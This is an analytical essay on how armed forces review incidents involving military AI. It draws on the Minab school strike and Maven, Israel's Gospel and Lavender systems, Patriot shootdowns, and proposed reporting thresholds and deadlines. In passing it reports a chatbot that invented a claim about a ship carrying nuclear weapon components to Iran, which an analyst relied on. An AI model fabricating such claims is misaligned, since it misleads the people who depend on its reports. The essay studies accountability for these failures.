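| USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | Loss of an airliner | US Central Command | 25 | 47 | Nobody punished, compensation agreed in 1996 | Aegis combat system |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 23 March 2003 | Loss of the aircraft | British board of inquiry | Up to 418 | 418 | Recommendations on identifying aircraft | Patriot's automatic classification |
| Hawija, Iraq, 3 June 2015 | Press reports in 2019 | Independent Dutch commission | Up to 3,526 | 3,526 | Money for the town, none for individual victims | None known |
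| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 3 October 2015 | Calls from the hospital and public outcry | US generals from outside the Afghan command | Up to 53 | 53 (summary), 209 (report) | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted | None known |
| Baghuz, Syria, 18 March 2019 | Press report in 2021 | US Army general | Up to 1,156 | 1,156 (summary) | Nobody punished, orders to improve reporting | None known |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 29 August 2021 | Reports of civilian deaths | Central Command, then the Air Force inspector general | Up to 19 | 66 (summary) | Nobody punished, condolence payments promised | None known |
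| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 1 April 2024 | Deaths of seven aid workers | Israeli army's fact-finding body | Up to 4 | 4 (summary) | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded | None known |
| Minab school, Iran, 28 February 2026 | Reports that a missile had hit a school | US general from outside Central Command | 32 to 61 | Unpublished after 271 | None announced | Maven |

### The school at Minab

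On the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April, a local prosecutor put the toll at 156. The building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but the Guard had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

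The Pentagon has said little on the record. In March, officials announced an investigation and said they had assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom they did not name. Airwars reports that by June the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted there could be a conclusive report.

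Central Command was more willing to announce conclusions about other sites, at least when those conclusions cleared it. The *New York Times* had documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Airwars reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said a "comprehensive assessment" had found no link to US munitions at 38 of the 39 sites, all except Minab.

### What officials told reporters

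Most of what is known about the investigation comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is Bloomberg's from September, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States had hit the school. The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven.

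The intelligence had been wrong for years. US databases listed the compound as a military site, although commercial satellite images suggest that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the strike's planners never saw the note.

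The outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Planners believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the agency. That may explain why nobody had checked the entry for so long.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes. Some users in Central Command expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Planners also had less time to recheck any target because there were more than 1,000 to hit that first day.

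CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places these warnings inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

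Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and analysts expected them in another. But each problem needs a different correction. If Maven's users had no warning, engineers can add one. If commanders saw warnings and ignored them, another warning will achieve little unless someone must respond to it before the strike can proceed. The logs should show which warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

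The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian harm teams may also have contributed. Torpey reports that fewer than 20 people remained across the department and that none of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of places that forces must not strike. The cuts removed people who might have caught the wrong label, but the label had already gone uncorrected during the years when the centre was fully staffed, and even a full team might not have checked that entry among 1,000.

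Bryant's other criticism would apply with or without AI. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common and that a targeter should treat an image as the start of the work. Crootof similarly argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, and that blaming the technology would be a mistake. Bloomberg's account partly supports this, because the same database entry could have misled a planner working from a printed list. But a planner who spent hours on the list would have had more chances to look the place up.

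### Palantir's denial

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

The denial is compatible with the officials' account. Software can do everything its contract requires and still lead people to expect more of it. To find out whether that happened, investigators would need the training materials, the screens users saw and whatever Palantir's staff told those users. After the strike, the company added features that review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The new features suggest such a check was feasible, though they don't prove the old version was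 defective.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. If that was also true at Minab, NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response would not cover the strike, because nothing would have malfunctioned.

### Why the report is still unpublished

The investigation was fairly quick. According to Cohen, the first two stages of battle damage assessment indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, at most 61 days after the strike. On 26 November, O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. At least 210 days had passed since the report was submitted, more than three times as long as the investigation took. The Pentagon is not known to have published the report since.

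A US official told CNN that the delay after April was due to the need to further examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish an interim account. About two dozen Democratic senators had asked for an unclassified one. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said that Congress had not received enough information.

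Bloomberg reported in October that the delay had a political reason: Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The elections passed without a release.

Central Command also skipped a review that its procedures normally include. In the third stage of battle damage assessment, analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered a third-stage assessment by early July. One official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced it, because the investigators had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data. But CNN's other sources said that both reviews could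 have gone ahead at the same time, and the investigators could have treated the agency's work as evidence from an interested party.

Those sources suspected that officials had another motive for not ordering a third-stage assessment. One in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

More immediately, the secrecy kept information from other commanders who were still bombing Iran and could have used it to avoid the same mistake. Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. A short warning to check the age of every target record could have helped the other commanders without revealing anything about the witnesses.

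Outside bodies published their findings first. Twelve days after the strike, Human Rights Watch said in *Iran* (2026) that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes on the school and on a sports facility were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Its finding therefore depends on the disputed view that recklessness is enough for a war crime, and on what commanders knew. The best evidence of what they knew is in the report that the Pentagon is withholding.

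### AI-generated targets in Gaza

Investigators have at least looked into the role of AI at Minab. No official inquiry is publicly known to have examined the systems Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, although anonymous Israeli officers described them to journalists early in the war.

In November 2023, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024, they reported on Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Their sources said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

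The army disputes this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own orders. The army had already described the Gospel on its website as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for a human researcher to compare with their own findings.

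An inquiry could use the logs to test much of this, and if the army's account is right, they would be its best defence.

The army's General Staff has a fact-finding mechanism that could start such an inquiry. It examines exceptional incidents and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. But it examines each attack separately, so it may never check how many other names the same software had wrongly marked. Individual cases also move slowly. In 2025 the British charity Action on Armed Violence found 52 reported Israeli investigations into alleged misconduct in Gaza and the West Bank. Of these, 39 were unresolved and seven had closed with no finding of fault.

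Human Rights Watch assessed the Gospel, Lavender and two other Israeli tools in 2024 and warned that they appeared to rely on flawed data. It had no access to the systems, so it worked from leaked material, official statements and press reports.

Microsoft, a supplier, carried out the review that had the clearest effect. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and the two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. Microsoft had found no evidence in an earlier review that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It opened a new review, and 50 days after the press reports it said it had cut the unit off from some of its services. Microsoft examined its own business records and not the customer's data, so it could establish a breach of its terms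 but not whether any particular strike had relied on the recordings.

### Insiders usually knew first

People inside the armed forces had important information early in several of these cases, but officials released it only after journalists published their own findings.

American aircraft bombed a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz in the last days of Islamic State's territorial rule. An Air Force lawyer soon reported the strike as a possible war crime and later took the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and to Congress. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a full review only in November 2021, 987 days after the strike and two weeks after the *New York Times* revealed it. The review took another 169 days, so about 85 per cent of the total time passed before it began. It found no violation of the law of war, but found that the military had reported the strike late and badly.

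**Hawija.** In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes, although the Americans had already told her ministry that there probably had been some. A broadcaster and a newspaper revealed in October 2019 that Dutch aircraft were responsible. The government then appointed a commission, which reported in January 2025. Weeks later, the ministry found video of the attack that officials had told the commission no longer existed.

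An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Within three hours, military analysts had concluded that at least three children had died, according to documents that the *New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2023. Yet three days after the strike, the most senior US military officer called it "righteous". Central Command admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, a week after the *Times* had shown that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid group.

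In each case, somebody noticed the harm and reported it internally, but the information reached people who could delay acting on it and had reasons to. A good reporting system therefore also needs a deadline for deciding what to do with a report. The sample exaggerates this problem, since an internal report that led to a prompt and competent review would seldom make the news.

Reviews began within days when outsiders could see at once that something had gone wrong. Nobody could hide the loss of an airliner, or an attack on a hospital whose staff phoned the military during the attack. AI errors will often be less visible. Torpey mentions a near miss in which an analyst relied on a chatbot's invented claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The public learned of the near miss from the press.

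### Speed and independence

The Israeli army's review of its own attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy was the fastest and one of the least independent. The army investigated the attack and dismissed two officers in four days. It concluded that officers had mistaken the aid workers for gunmen and broken army procedures. World Central Kitchen replied that the army could not credibly investigate its own failure.

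Australia sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine the case because one of the dead was Australian. He reported 123 days after the attack that the Israeli army's inquiry had been timely and, with some exceptions, sufficient. His review supported the main facts found by that quick inquiry. But the Military Advocate General had still not decided whether to prosecute anyone, and Binskin could examine only what Israel chose to show him.

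The Vincennes inquiry got the technical sequence largely right but left out a fact that embarrassed the government. A rear admiral on Central Command's own staff finished the inquiry in 25 days, and three weeks later the Pentagon published a censored version, which did not disclose that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed the ship's location only in 1992, when *Newsweek* and ABC News reported on the case.

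Investigators with more independence were not necessarily much slower. Generals from outside the Afghan command investigated the Kunduz strike in no more than 53 days. The Air Force inspector general, who did not work for Central Command, met a 45-day deadline for reviewing the Kabul strike. At Minab, an outside general needed about two months. These were single events with plenty of American records, so a review of software used in hundreds of strikes would take longer. Even so, the cases offer little evidence that a force must choose between speed and independence.

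Minab shows that independence also depends on who controls the report. The investigator came from outside Central Command, but the command commissioned the investigation and received the findings, which it was still reviewing in July. Torpey adds that several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at the command's headquarters. None of this proves that anyone altered the findings, but the organisation with the most to lose from the report has been able to delay it. It could not have done so if the investigator had sent the report to the inspector general or Congress on the same day as to the command.

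### Whether anyone examined the machine

The Vincennes inquiry examined the ship's automated system, Aegis, and concluded that it had worked as designed and that crew members, under stress, had misread correct data. Admiral William Crowe, who endorsed the report, nevertheless suggested improving the displays. Crootof instead calls automation bias a primary cause, because Aegis showed the airliner with a fighter's symbol and the crew deferred to it. On the inquiry's account, the crew trusted the screen too little, since it also showed the aircraft climbing. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different information on the screen, but a reviewer who asks only whether the system worked would miss that possibility.

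The inquiries into the Patriot air-defence system went further. The British board found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, when they should have covered only the few that Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification signal had also failed, and the Patriot crew had very little time to decide whether to fire. Both men in the Tornado died. Because the board had found the problem with the criteria, it could recommend changing the software as well as the training.

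On 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado was shot down and before those findings came out, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the first accident, units had started keeping their launchers on standby, but this stopgap did not address the system's automatic mode. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an order to make the launchers ready, meant only as a precaution, caused a system in automatic mode to fire at once. Central Command published its report on White's death about 20 months later. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It called for more human control.

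The Patriot inquiries had advantages that a review of a targeting system may lack. The victims were allied aircrew, so a second government had a strong interest in finding the cause and access to technical evidence. Everyone also knew immediately that the target was wrong. In Gaza, the Israeli army disputes who many of the dead were, and no foreign government is known to have examined the targeting software on their behalf.

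The New York Times reported in March that the Minab investigators had considered whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. Officials later told Bloomberg that Maven's users had trusted it too much. That may be right, but the investigators could test it by running the school's record through the stored version of the software to see whether the screen showed how old the information was.

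## Choosing triggers, thresholds and deadlines

No single type of review could have covered everything that went wrong at Minab. A debrief would have recorded that the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen. A civilian harm assessment would have counted the dead, and a prosecutor would have asked what the planners knew. An auditor might have discovered years earlier that analysts were noting changes in a system the planners couldn't see. A scheme therefore needs several types of review, and whoever sets it up has to decide how they fit together.

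The table compares the six types. Its entries generalise across countries, and those on cost and independence are rough judgements.

| | After a mission | After an incident | Suspected violation of law | On request | Breach of a code or contract | Renewed review of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The unit | A commander or safety authority | A commander or prosecutor | A minister, auditor, legislature or court | Anyone can complain about a professional, but only the parties can enforce a contract | The authority that approved the system |
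| Threshold | None | Harm, cost or malfunction | A credible allegation, and reasonable grounds for a criminal case | The right to ask | A plausible breach | A date, a substantial change or new information |
| Speed | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Months to years | A day to several years | Months to years | Weeks to months |
| Independence | Low | Varies | High if prosecutors are outside the chain of command | High for auditors and courts | Fairly high, but with little access to secrets | Moderate |
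| Cost | Low for each mission, high in total | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | High if staff monitor the system permanently |
| Publicity | Almost none | Often a summary | Trials are mostly public, dropped cases often not | Often a report without the secret parts | Often none | Almost none |
| Possible outcomes | New tactics or settings | Repairs, grounding, condolence payments, reprimands | Punishment or compensation | Recommendations or orders | Expulsion, loss of a licence, end of a contract | New limits, retraining of the model, withdrawal |
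| What it overlooks | Errors that looked right on the screen | Near misses and slow decline | Errors that nobody intended | Whatever nobody thought to ask | People outside the profession, and whether the system is safe | Individual conduct and harm already done |

If many units share a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, the renewed review of the system is the review most likely to deal with it. But its reviewers seldom see a mission, so they depend on findings from the other reviews. An office outside the units that use the system should therefore keep one register of all reports and decide which reviews each report needs.

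### Events and decision-makers

A good definition of an incident lists things that people on duty can observe. An operator can see that a drone has picked out a farmer as a target, but not whether the model's performance has degraded. The list of reportable events might include:

- a death or injury in an operation that used the system, whether or not it malfunctioned
- a wrong identification, even if an operator stopped the attack
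- action outside the permitted area, time or type of target
- a failed attempt to overrule the system or switch it off
- a missing log
- a change in the software, the mission, the surroundings or the operator's role
- a transfer of the system to another force
- a change in the law.

Changes in the law are easy to overlook because the system and what people know about it can stay the same. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched in 2023, recommends legal audits after deployment to take account of new rulings, norms and treaties. A model may also keep biases from its original deployment, so Persi Paoli and Afina want forces to retrain and revalidate a system before they sell it or use it for another purpose.

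The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than most military rules do. The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other serious consequences, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. "Indirectly" should cover software that only recommended a target. But a near miss doesn't count, because the harm must have actually happened.

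Drafters can find most gaps in a definition by applying it to past failures before they adopt it. A definition that requires a malfunction leaves out the Vincennes shootdown, where the inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and one that requires a casualty leaves out the chatbot that made up a cargo of nuclear weapon components.

For each event, the rules should name which post receives the report, which decides the response and which can overrule that decision. GC REAIM recommends mapping everyone's role over the whole life of a system, so that nobody can assume someone else was responsible. A named officer with a deputy is safer than a committee, which may stop meeting. That officer should not have bought or approved the system, or ordered the attack under review.

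### A threshold for twelve platoons

Thresholds are hardest to set for errors that seem trivial individually. Kwik proposes that platoons pool their reports, but does not say how many should trigger a review.

Suppose twelve platoons fly the same type of drone. Each normally reports one misidentification every four months, so headquarters expects three reports a month. These are near misses, in which the drone selected a civilian as a target and the operator stopped the attack. (A single death should trigger a review.) One month, ten reports arrive, each from a different platoon.

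Suppose eight platoons each make one report in the same month. If the rules require a review only when a single platoon makes three reports in a month, there would be no review. Headquarters would open one if it added the reports together and set the threshold at eight.

Whether eight is a sensible threshold depends on how often chance alone would produce that many reports in a month. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of any number of events when they happen independently at a known average rate. With an average of three, the probability of exactly *k* reports is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! counts as 1). The probabilities for zero to seven reports add up to 98.8 per cent, so eight or more would arrive by chance in about 1.2 per cent of months, or roughly once in seven years. Ten or more would arrive in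 0.11 per cent of months.

The local threshold produces more false alarms, even though it missed this fault. At the normal rate, at least one of the twelve platoons would reach three reports by chance in about 2.6 per cent of months. If the true average across all twelve rose to ten reports a month, at least one platoon would reach three in just under half of months, but its commander might well look for a local cause.

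These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Errors happen independently. If one crowded market produces five errors in an afternoon, false alarms will be more common than the calculation suggests.
- The platoons fly about as much each month. If they fly twice as much, headquarters should expect six reports, and the chance of eight or more rises to about 26 per cent. It is safer to set the threshold per hundred flights.
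- The normal rate is known. A new system has no history, so headquarters has to start from test results and correct the figure after a few months.
- Platoons report every error.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. The table shows what happens if headquarters keeps its threshold at eight while platoons report only some of their errors.

| Errors in an average month | Share reported | Reports expected | Chance of eight or more reports |
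|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal) | All | 3 | 1.2% |
| 10 | All | 10 | 78% |
| 10 | Half | 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 1.2% |

If platoons report only 30 per cent of their errors, a month with more than three times the usual number looks normal. Headquarters can compensate if it knows the reporting rate. If platoons report half their errors, headquarters should expect 1.5 reports in a normal month and could lower the threshold to five reports. Chance alone would produce five or more in about 1.9 per cent of normal months, and headquarters would detect a rise to ten errors about 56 per cent of the time.

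The even spread of the ten reports is also suspicious. Ten reports falling at random among twelve equally active platoons would all come from different platoons only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Perhaps platoons stop reporting after the first error, or a clerk deletes a platoon's second report as a duplicate.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when it is reached. With full reporting, a threshold of six would detect the rise to ten errors in 93 per cent of months, compared with 78 per cent for a threshold of eight, but would give a false alarm about once a year. Six is better if the response is a day's work for an engineer, but eight may be better if headquarters has to ground every drone. A force could use both, with an inquiry at six and restrictions on flying at eight.

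### Deadlines in European AI law and civil aviation

Two civilian schemes offer models for deadlines, although neither applies to armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its reporting deadlines, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, bind providers of "high-risk" AI, the companies that put it on the market. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets rules for investigating civil air accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention.

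| Interval | AI Act, Article 73 | ICAO Annex 13 | Suggested military deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | As quickly as possible | 24 hours for a death or injury, 72 hours for other events |
| Report to decision | The authority must act within 7 days | None, since states must investigate every accident | 7 days |
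| Opening to finding | "Without delay" | Preliminary report within 30 days, final report within 12 months if possible | Preliminary findings within 30 days, final report within 90 days for one event or 12 months for a fault in many units |
| Finding to correction | No separate limit | Reply to each safety recommendation within 90 days | Warning to other units within 24 hours, reply to each recommendation within 60 days |
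| Finding to publication | None | Public statement on each anniversary until the final report appears | Public summary within 30 days |

The European deadlines are too long for a war. At the 1,000 strikes a day that American forces reached in Iran, a force would carry out 15,000 more before the general 15-day limit expired. The deadlines are also largely untested in civilian life. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes this as a delay to a different chapter of the Act from the one containing Article 73, which sets the deadlines. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on the Annex III uses before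 that date.

Article 73's rule for when the reporting deadline starts is worth copying. The latest date for a report depends on when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, so the provider has a reason to make its customers report incidents to it quickly. A military deadline could similarly run from the moment anyone in the force or at the supplier learns of the event. In the Kabul case, it would have started within three hours, when analysts concluded that children had died.

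The provider may also send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A force at war may need to fix dangerous software the same night, and it can still follow this rule if someone first copies the old version and notifies the investigators.

Aviation has the better model for long investigations. The preliminary report gives other airlines the basic facts while investigators are still working on the cause, and Annex 13 requires investigators to recommend urgent safety measures at any stage. If the investigation runs late, the anniversary statement requires investigators to account to the public. Compliance is far from perfect, though, and IATA, the airlines' association, has complained that states publish many final reports late or never.

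The suggested 90-day deadline for reviewing a single event should be realistic, since the outside investigations of the Kunduz, Kabul and Minab strikes each took about two months or less. Under the suggested rule, the Pentagon would have had to publish a summary of the Minab findings by the end of May 2026. Units in combat will sometimes need longer, and the next level of command could then grant an extension and record the reason.

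### Several reviews of one event

Reviews that run at the same time can interfere with each other. In September 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater killed at least 14 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. State Department investigators required the guards to describe the shooting and promised not to use their statements against them in a criminal case. A judge dismissed the charges at the end of 2009 because prosecutors had used those statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014.

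The State Department had good reason to ask questions quickly, but the answers caused problems once they reached the prosecutors. American courts can exclude both a compelled statement and any evidence derived from it, so even the results of a software test might become unusable if the idea for the test came from an operator whom a commander had ordered to talk. Other countries have different rules, but most protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves.

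A force can reduce the risk by fixing the order in advance:

1. Within hours, a technician copies the logs, the model and its settings, and stops any automatic deletion. The copy goes to someone outside the unit.
2. On the same day, headquarters warns other users of the system. It can describe the danger without naming anyone or repeating what a witness said.
3. Within 72 hours, a prosecutor or military lawyer makes a first decision on whether there may have been a crime. Until then, nobody orders a possible suspect to give a statement, although commanders can still ask what they need to know to protect lives.
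4. If there may have been a crime, criminal investigators question the possible suspects first. Safety investigators work on the copies of the software meanwhile and interview other witnesses by agreement with the prosecutor.
5. Logs, test results and wreckage go to every review. Confidential or compelled statements stay with the review that took them, and its staff record who has read them.
6. A disciplinary inquiry into a suspect's conduct waits, but the review of the system continues.

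A parliamentary committee should talk to the prosecutor before it questions a suspect in public. It can usually ask officials about testing and procurement without any risk to a trial.

The prosecutor's priority needs limits, because a criminal case can last for years. A request to delay another review could expire after 30 days unless the prosecutor renews it and gives reasons. Such requests should not be able to delay a warning or keep a dangerous system in use. When the criminal case ends, the office that keeps the register can restart any delayed reviews.

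### Missed deadlines and unfinished corrections

The rules also need to specify what happens when someone misses a deadline. If an officer has not decided within seven days, the case could pass to the next level and an investigation could open automatically, so the officer would gain nothing by waiting. A late report could go to the inspector general or a parliamentary committee as it stands.

A case should also move to a higher authority when the person handling it can't resolve it. This happens if a second unit reports the same fault, if the evidence points to the commander who would otherwise decide, or if a supplier refuses to hand over a log. For example, the platoon's commander can deal with a badly mounted camera, but a fault in the drone's model has to go to the authority that approved the drone.

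GC REAIM recommends revising operating procedures after a correction, using what was learned. Someone who did not make the correction should then check that it works, that every unit has installed it and that nobody is still following the old instructions. A list of which version each unit runs makes it quick to check installation.

The monthly reports can show whether the correction worked. Suppose the fault had raised the platoons' reports to an average of ten a month. If the correction had no effect, three or fewer reports would arrive in only about 1 per cent of months. A month with three reports is therefore good evidence of improvement, provided that the platoons flew as much as before and were just as willing to report. If they had stopped trusting the drones and left them on the ground, the number would fall even if the software had not improved.

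### Faults that cross borders

When several countries buy the same system, an incident in one may be the only warning the others get. GC REAIM proposes an international repository that sorts military AI incidents into common categories, and a cycle of self-assessment and peer review in which states compare their progress. It also calls on states to negotiate a legally binding agreement on preventing AI incidents.

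Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents in the 1960s. GC REAIM attributes the agreement's success to its focus on accidental encounters that could have led to a war neither side wanted. This focus suits autonomous patrol boats that meet in disputed waters. States' interests overlap less when software mistakes civilians for soldiers, because disclosing the fault could help an enemy exploit it and victims claim compensation.

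Allies who use the same model could begin by sharing alerts that give only the version, the error and the conditions in which it occurred. Each ally could then test its own copy, and the one reporting the incident would not have to disclose where it happened.

GC REAIM's other proposals cover much of what a national scheme needs, including audit trails, incident reporting and regular after-action reviews. The audit trails would record training data, software updates and the points at which people intervened. But GC REAIM sets no review deadlines or numerical thresholds, so a government could adopt all of its recommendations and still leave a report unpublished for years.

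### 480 incidents compared with civilian rules

A rule has no effect if nobody notices the event it covers. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether accountability rules leave visible traces when civilian AI fails. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems. They excluded cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes.

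Software then searched the records for evidence that organisations had met nine provisions. These came from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. For example, it counted words such as "recall" and "shutdown" as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system.

| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring after a system is on the market | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
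| AI Act, reporting of serious incidents | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it covered |
| NIST, continuous monitoring | Evidence in 9.4% |
| NIST, recall, suspension or withdrawal | Evidence in 57.5% |
| GDPR provisions together | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of the 219 incidents they covered |

Organisations withdrew systems far more often than they visibly monitored them, and usually withdrew them only after harm. Their own monitoring revealed 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest. By the study's measure, organisations at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5 per cent of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others.

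The scoring method exaggerates that gap. The software judged monitoring partly by how an incident came to light, so incidents that monitoring had revealed were bound to score well. The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, at 95.8 per cent against 58.1. Mumtaz and colleagues also warn that 24 is a small number, that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies found and corrected quietly.

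The study shows how little people can learn from the public record about whether reporting rules work. It does not show that anyone broke the law, because a company may have reported an incident to a regulator without any journalist mentioning it, and the postponed European rules did not yet apply to most of these systems. Military incidents are even harder for outsiders to see, so a force that waits for a newspaper to report a fault may wait much longer than a company would.

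### Self-judgement, overload and fear of blame

Even when commanders cannot investigate their own attacks, units and suppliers may still be able to judge themselves. A unit that calculates its own normal error rate can set it so high that the review threshold is never reached. A supplier that decides what counts as an error can classify a misidentified civilian as an "ambiguous object". The office that keeps the register should therefore set the normal error rate and the error categories. Kwik cites a suggestion that automatic recording could also make it harder for witnesses to collude, since the system collects the data without them.

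Too many alarms can undermine even an independent office. Suppose it tracks 100 kinds of error, each with a threshold that chance alone reaches in 1.2 per cent of months. It should expect about 14 false alarms a year. If each takes an engineer two days, that is 28 days of work, which a force can easily spare. But if each one grounds a fleet, commanders will soon demand higher thresholds. The first response to an alarm should therefore be quick and cause little disruption, unless someone is in danger.

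There can also be more real incidents than reviewers can handle. Reviewers should then take deaths first and combine reports of the same fault into one case, while still counting each report. They should never close a case just because it is old. A force could tie its use of a system to its capacity to review it. For instance, if more than 20 cases about one system were overdue, units would have to use it less or headquarters would have to find more reviewers.

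Fear of blame is harder to measure because it leaves no record. The unit that reports most honestly looks like the worst, especially if headquarters ranks units by their number of reports. GC REAIM recommends secure channels within the chain of command for operators to report misuse or malfunctions. Operators who fear that chain also need a way to report outside it, as the Geneva Academy and Red Cross guidelines require. Reports of near misses are the most worth protecting, since US Army doctrine, which Kwik quotes, already expects units to learn from near misses to prevent civilian casualties.

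Reviewers can estimate how many misidentifications go unreported by checking a random sample of missions. If they find 20 in the sample and operators had reported ten of them, the reporting rate is about half. The reviewers will also miss some errors, so the true rate may be lower. Headquarters could then lower the twelve platoons' threshold from eight to five while it finds out why operators did not report the rest.
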